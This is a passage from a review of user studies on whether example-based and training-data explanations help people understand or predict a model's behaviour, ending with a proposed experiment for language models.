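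Across the two tasks, participants chose ten examples in 64% of their answers and five in 16%. Nobody chose one or two. Participants said that a group gave them a better overview of the error and let them check their own theory of what went wrong. They wanted variety within the group, but not so many examples that the analysis became unmanageable. They had no significant preference among the three kinds of effect. Nobody chose the effect that influence methods usually estimate, which is the change in loss from removing one example.

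The preference for ten examples is limited evidence of how many examples help people understand a model. Ten was the maximum, so some participants may have wanted more. Some tried every setting and submitted the one with the largest performance gain. Changing ten examples will often affect the model more than changing one, so these participants may have chosen ten for that effect and not because they could learn from ten examples. The preference also may not apply to documents, which take much longer to inspect than photographs or table rows. The survey did not test whether people who saw ten examples diagnosed the error better than people who saw five.

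The common pitfalls listed in Microsoft's design guidance include showing too few examples, showing too many, and using similarity criteria that mean nothing to the user. Gradient similarity could easily be such a criterion.

### Asking people whether an explanation helped

Nematov and colleagues ran a user study of AIDE, the method that shows supporting and opposing examples in separate lists, with 33 unpaid volunteers, including professors, doctoral students and master's students. The volunteers saw explanations of a correct prediction, a wrong one and an ambiguous one, with instructions on how to interpret each list. They rated how much they agreed with statements about the explanations.

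In the detailed counts, 31 of the 33 participants agreed that the explanation helped them understand the correct prediction. The number fell to 26 for the wrong prediction and 24 for the ambiguous one, the two cases where a user is more likely to need help. The contrast between lists improved understanding according to 32 of the 33. For the wrong prediction, 88% of the more expert participants found the list of ordinary supporting examples useful, compared with 63% for each of the two opposing lists. This highest-rated list is also the closest to what a simple ranking already provides.

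These ratings can't show that AIDE selects better examples than another method, because no participant saw another method's examples. Nematov and colleagues deliberately left out a comparison because AIDE shows more material than competing methods, and they worried that participants would guess which method was theirs and favour it. They acknowledge that a larger study with a control group would have been more convincing. Asking participants to predict the classifier's output would also have reduced the risk of bias, because guessing what the researchers hope for would not help them predict it.

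*The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) compared two kinds of examples with 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where people draw an object and a neural network tries to recognise it. Some users saw "normative" examples, which were training drawings of the object they had been asked to draw, while others saw "comparative" examples, which were similar-looking drawings of different objects.

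When the network failed to recognise a drawing, users who saw normative examples felt they understood the system better and thought it was more capable. Comparative examples did not always improve people's opinion of the system. The researchers suggest that these examples sometimes exposed its limitations and surprised people. If so, users gave lower ratings to the examples that showed them more about where the network fails. The study measured feelings and impressions, so we don't know which group could have predicted the network's next mistake.

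Studies of language models also use this kind of judgement. *CafGa* (2025), a tool that explains these models' outputs by highlighting parts of the input, was evaluated in two stages. First, people with no experience of such explanations built their own. Then four participants who work with AI compared these with automatic explanations and picked the most helpful. Their choices are evidence about what experts find helpful, but the explanations did not involve training examples.

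### Testing what people can predict

In a more demanding test, people predict what the model will do. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) used this test in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* and varied which training examples people saw. In Bayesian teaching, a teacher picks the examples most likely to lead a particular learner to a particular conclusion. Here the learner is a person, represented by a second model during selection, and the conclusion is the label an image classifier gave to a photograph.

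Suppose the classifier labelled a photograph "flagpole" and the alternative was "barn". Each candidate set contains two training photographs of flagpoles and two of barns. The stand-in learner works out how probable the target photograph would be if it belonged with the flagpoles, and how probable if it belonged with the barns. The score of the set is

P(target given the flagpoles) / [P(target given the flagpoles) + P(target given the barns)]

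If the target fits both pairs equally well, the set scores 0.5. If the target is five times as probable given the flagpoles, the set scores 5/6, or about 0.83. The team called a set helpful if it scored above 0.8. Under this rule, a helpful set is one that would teach the label to someone else, whether or not its examples influenced the classifier during training.

The 631 online participants each guessed which of two labels a robot would choose for 150 photographs. They were told that the robot had been trained to classify images but sometimes made mistakes. It mislabeled 100 of the photographs. Some participants saw no examples, some saw helpful sets, and some saw "random" ones. Some also saw saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that mattered most to the classifier.

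The table compares people who saw category names, helpful examples and saliency maps with people who saw only the names. Yang and colleagues report the results in the first three rows. The last row is a calculation that assumes the success rates would stay the same with a more accurate classifier.

| Correct guesses about the classifier | No explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When it was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
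| When it was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Overall, in the experiment | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Overall, if it were right 90% of the time | 80.0% | 75.4% |

Without an explanation, people mostly assumed that the classifier would give the same answer they would. The explanation made them more willing to expect a mistake, which improved their predictions because two-thirds of the classifier's answers were mistakes. A participant who always predicted a mistake would have scored 67%, well above either group. At the success rates in the table, the explanation improves overall prediction only if the classifier is right less than about 64% of the time. The explanation did help people recognise errors, but the overall gain of five points would not carry over to a system that is usually right.

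The better error detection apparently came from the saliency maps rather than the examples. When Yang and colleagues analysed each part of the explanation separately, saliency maps made people better at predicting the classifier's mistakes but worse at predicting its correct answers. Seeing examples rather than none had no significant effect on either.

Among people who saw examples, helpful sets led to better predictions than random sets when the classifier was right, roughly doubling the odds of a correct guess. That would raise a success rate of 70% to about 83%. When the classifier was wrong, the difference was small and not statistically significant. Examples were most useful for categories people did not know well, such as two similar breeds of terrier.

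However, the researchers chose the random sets so that their scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, rather than drawing them at random from the training data. About half of these sets would have steered the stand-in learner towards the wrong guess, so part of the helpful sets' advantage comes from the harm done by misleading ones. Schoenegger and Roth's random selections are ordinary random draws, and most would probably be irrelevant to the output rather than suggestive of a different one.

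The stand-in learner was built from the same network as the classifier, so it tends to make the same mistakes. This may be why examples did not help with errors. Examples that lead this network to call a barn a flagpole may not persuade a person who can see a barn. This is a serious gap for explaining language models, because people often ask for an explanation when an answer is wrong or strange.

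The pilot study by Kim and colleagues tested whether it helps to show exceptions alongside typical examples. It compared raw images, prototypes alone, prototypes with "criticisms" (the exceptions), and a uniform random sample. Participants answered 21 questions built around groups of images. A peer reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, summarised the result by saying that people performed best with both prototypes and criticisms. This favours a selection that covers exceptions as well as typical cases. But it was a small first test, and it examined how well people understood a set of images, not how well they understood what a model had learned from one.

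Poor explanations can also be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a study of image classifiers in which 1,150 online participants studied a few of a classifier's decisions, some with explanations, and then predicted its decisions on new images. Uninformative explanations left people worse at predicting than no explanation did. The explanations highlighted parts of images, so the result may not apply to training examples. It is still a reason to include a group that sees no explanation. Without one, researchers can't tell whether a new selection rule beat random examples because it helped people or because the random examples confused them.

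### Why people can like a misleading set

In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues asked people to choose between sets of examples. People slightly preferred helpful sets to random ones and strongly preferred them to misleading ones. Their preferences therefore agreed with the selection rule, even though the sets it chose had not clearly helped anyone predict the classifier's mistakes, which the preference test alone would not have shown.

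A set can also become more persuasive under the scoring formula by becoming less representative. Suppose the target photograph has a probability of 0.2 given the flagpoles and 0.2 given the barns, for a score of 0.5. If we keep the flagpoles and swap the barns for two unusual ones that give the target a probability of 0.04, the score rises to 0.83. The reader now sees a clear contrast and has a good chance of guessing the label, but may also conclude that barns look nothing like the target, even though many barns in the training data do look like it.

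*Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes the success of an explanation as how far it shifts the user's belief in a desired direction. This measure is sensible if the desired belief about the model is accurate. But if a company wants users to believe that its model is reliable, a selection of examples that hides the model's failures would score well.

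The developer in the wildfire story could be misled in this way. If she asks why the model answered "dry weather" and sees five reliable articles about the Hawaii fires, she would probably rate them highly because they are relevant and agree with the answer. But she would not learn from them about the conspiracy post in the same training data, or that the model often repeats its claim. The articles may explain the answer she asked about, but they don't show how the model answers the question in general.

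People may also draw conclusions about the world from an explanation of a model. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions* reports two experiments with an AI system that predicted salaries. A counterfactual explanation tells the user how the prediction would change if a factor changed. People who saw these explanations gave higher estimates of how strongly the factors cause salaries, but not of how well the factors predict them. The experiments did not test training documents, but these could have a similar effect, since five articles that agree with an answer look like five pieces of evidence that it is true.

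A dishonest presenter could also mislead readers by picking the attribution method whose results fit their claim and ignoring the others, as *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns. A reader who sees only the finished list could not tell that this had happened.

Trust is a poor substitute for understanding because an explanation that increases trust is useful when the model is right but harmful when it is wrong. Researchers therefore ask whether explanations help people rely on a system only when they should. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) describes the results across many domains as mixed.

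### From the score to the reader

None of these studies tested whether a selection with a higher selection relevance score helps readers more. There is reason to doubt that it would, because the score compares gradients, which readers can't see, and doesn't account for the length or clarity of the documents.

An experiment could follow Yang and colleagues' design. Participants would see a prompt, the model's answer and a selection of training documents, and then guess which of two answers the same model gave to a related prompt. Different groups would see top-ranked, balanced or random selections of about the same length, and one group would see no documents. The researchers would report results separately for the model's right and wrong answers, because participants can sometimes raise their average score just by being more suspicious of the model.

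BM25 needs special care in such a test because its documents share words with the output, so readers may find them relevant whether or not the score has any value. Comparing BM25 with DataInf would mix the effect of the score with that of the shared words. A better comparison would use the top ten documents and the balanced ten from the same BM25 ranking. Both sets share many words with the output, but the balanced one scored about 8 dB higher in Schoenegger and Roth's benchmark. If readers predicted the model's behavior equally well from both, the extra 8 dB would not help them, at least on this task.

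The test would also need prompts where the model's answer is hard to guess, including some where the model is wrong. People in the image experiment predicted 85% of the classifier's correct answers without help, by assuming that it would agree with them. Readers would probably do the same with a language model on easy factual questions, which would leave little room for any selection of examples to improve their guesses.
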